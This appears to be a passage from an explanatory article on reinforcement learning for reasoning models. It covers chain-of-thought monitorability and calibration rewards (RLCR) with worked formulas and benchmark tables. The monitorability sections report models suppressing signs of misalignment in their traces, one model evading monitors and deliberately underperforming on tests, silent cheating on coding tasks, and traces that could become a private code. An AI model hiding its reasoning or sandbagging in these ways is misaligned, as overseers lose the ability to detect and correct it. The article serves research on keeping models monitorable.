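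OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how easily monitors could read the trained models. The reviewer mostly agrees but points out that these tests could miss a rare effect. If 0.1% of the affected rollouts mentioned a worrying goal and the grader marked them down, that would be only 15 rollouts in a million. A very large training run might still contain enough of them to teach the model not to mention such goals. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that the grading made these models suppress signs of misalignment.

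Traces may also become less informative even when graders never see them. According to Redwood Research, the effects of training on outputs can carry over to the trace, and a model trained on an older model's text can inherit that model's patterns.

### When traces get harder to monitor anyway

For a while, the evidence on ungraded traces was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study that instructed models to change their traces, for example by avoiding a particular word. Most of the tested models complied less than 10% of the time, and RLVR reduced their ability to do so more than tenfold.

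GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke this pattern. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its traces were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks had no trace, only tool calls.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. When researchers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests that encouraged it, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, the system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* report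 a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests.

The evidence so far is not enough to blame the decline on grading. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. The safety experts it interviewed worried mostly that other companies would take the technique further.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better next-token prediction and some architecture changes help a model solve problems without writing any reasoning. Yu and colleagues found empty traces when models could do this. The OpenAI paper also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace. The March finding on reinforcement learning was different, so the effect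 probably depends on the model and the training. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

This strengthens the case for training traces deliberately, since leaving them alone may not preserve them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a final training stage that rewards the *mutual information* between a trace and the model's output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. It made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and it also helped with models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded.

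In the coding example, this reward would favour the agent that admits to cheating over the one that cheats silently, because only the admission helps predict what the agent does. It avoids the most dangerous incentive, to make the trace look innocent. But mutual information doesn't require ordinary language, so in principle a private code that predicts the output would get the same reward as a clear explanation. People would still have to check that they can read the trace.

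The better policy depends on what the trace is for. With a small mathematics model that nobody needs to monitor, the main risk of step scores is the kind of padding that Gao and colleagues saw, and better reasoning may be worth that risk. With an agent that can act on real systems, developers have good reason to keep judgements of its intentions out of the reward, even if they reward some connection between its trace and its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now tests monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which would help under either policy.

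### Why guessing pays

A correctness reward also ignores how sure the model is. Suppose a search agent has learned that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* but hasn't found his birthplace. Its best guess, Cincinnati, has a 60% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.6 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better choice, and would be even if the chance were 1%. Any confidence the model states with its answer has no effect on the reward.

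Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer, and trained them with the reward

$$R = v - (q - v)^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The next table shows what the guess of Cincinnati would earn.

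| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term disappears only when $q = p$, so the expected reward for an answer is highest when the model states the actual chance that the answer is right. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right. If Los Angeles has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is at most 0.09.

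Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, earns −0.24 on average, while an absurd answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model would therefore do best by being wrong on purpose. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, causes the same problem even with the correctness reward included. The 60% answer then earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, still less than the absurd answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with the Brier score and other suitable bounded scores.

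This reward doesn't teach a model to decline to answer. An answer with any chance of being right gets a slightly higher reward on average than no answer, so the model still guesses, but a user can ignore answers below a chosen confidence. The reward also doesn't discourage invalid reasoning, since solution C still gets full marks if the model states a confidence of 1.

### How well the confidence reward works

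Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The last two columns show averages over six other benchmarks. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

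| Method | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Other accuracy (%) | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward + classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The correctness reward made calibration worse only on benchmarks other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell, probably because the model remained very confident and answered correctly more often. RLCR nearly eliminated this error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

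A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model got about 62% of HotpotQA answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 62%, it would have almost no calibration error. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, RLCR gives the right one the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

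Part of the improvement comes from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, but the reward matters more. Adding that instruction to the model trained on correctness lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the instruction from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

In mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost the same. A cold start on 500 examples with discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 reduced the error further, to 0.08. But it also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew.

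When the model answered the same question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave more accurate results than a plain majority vote. Outside the training domain, though, an average error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.
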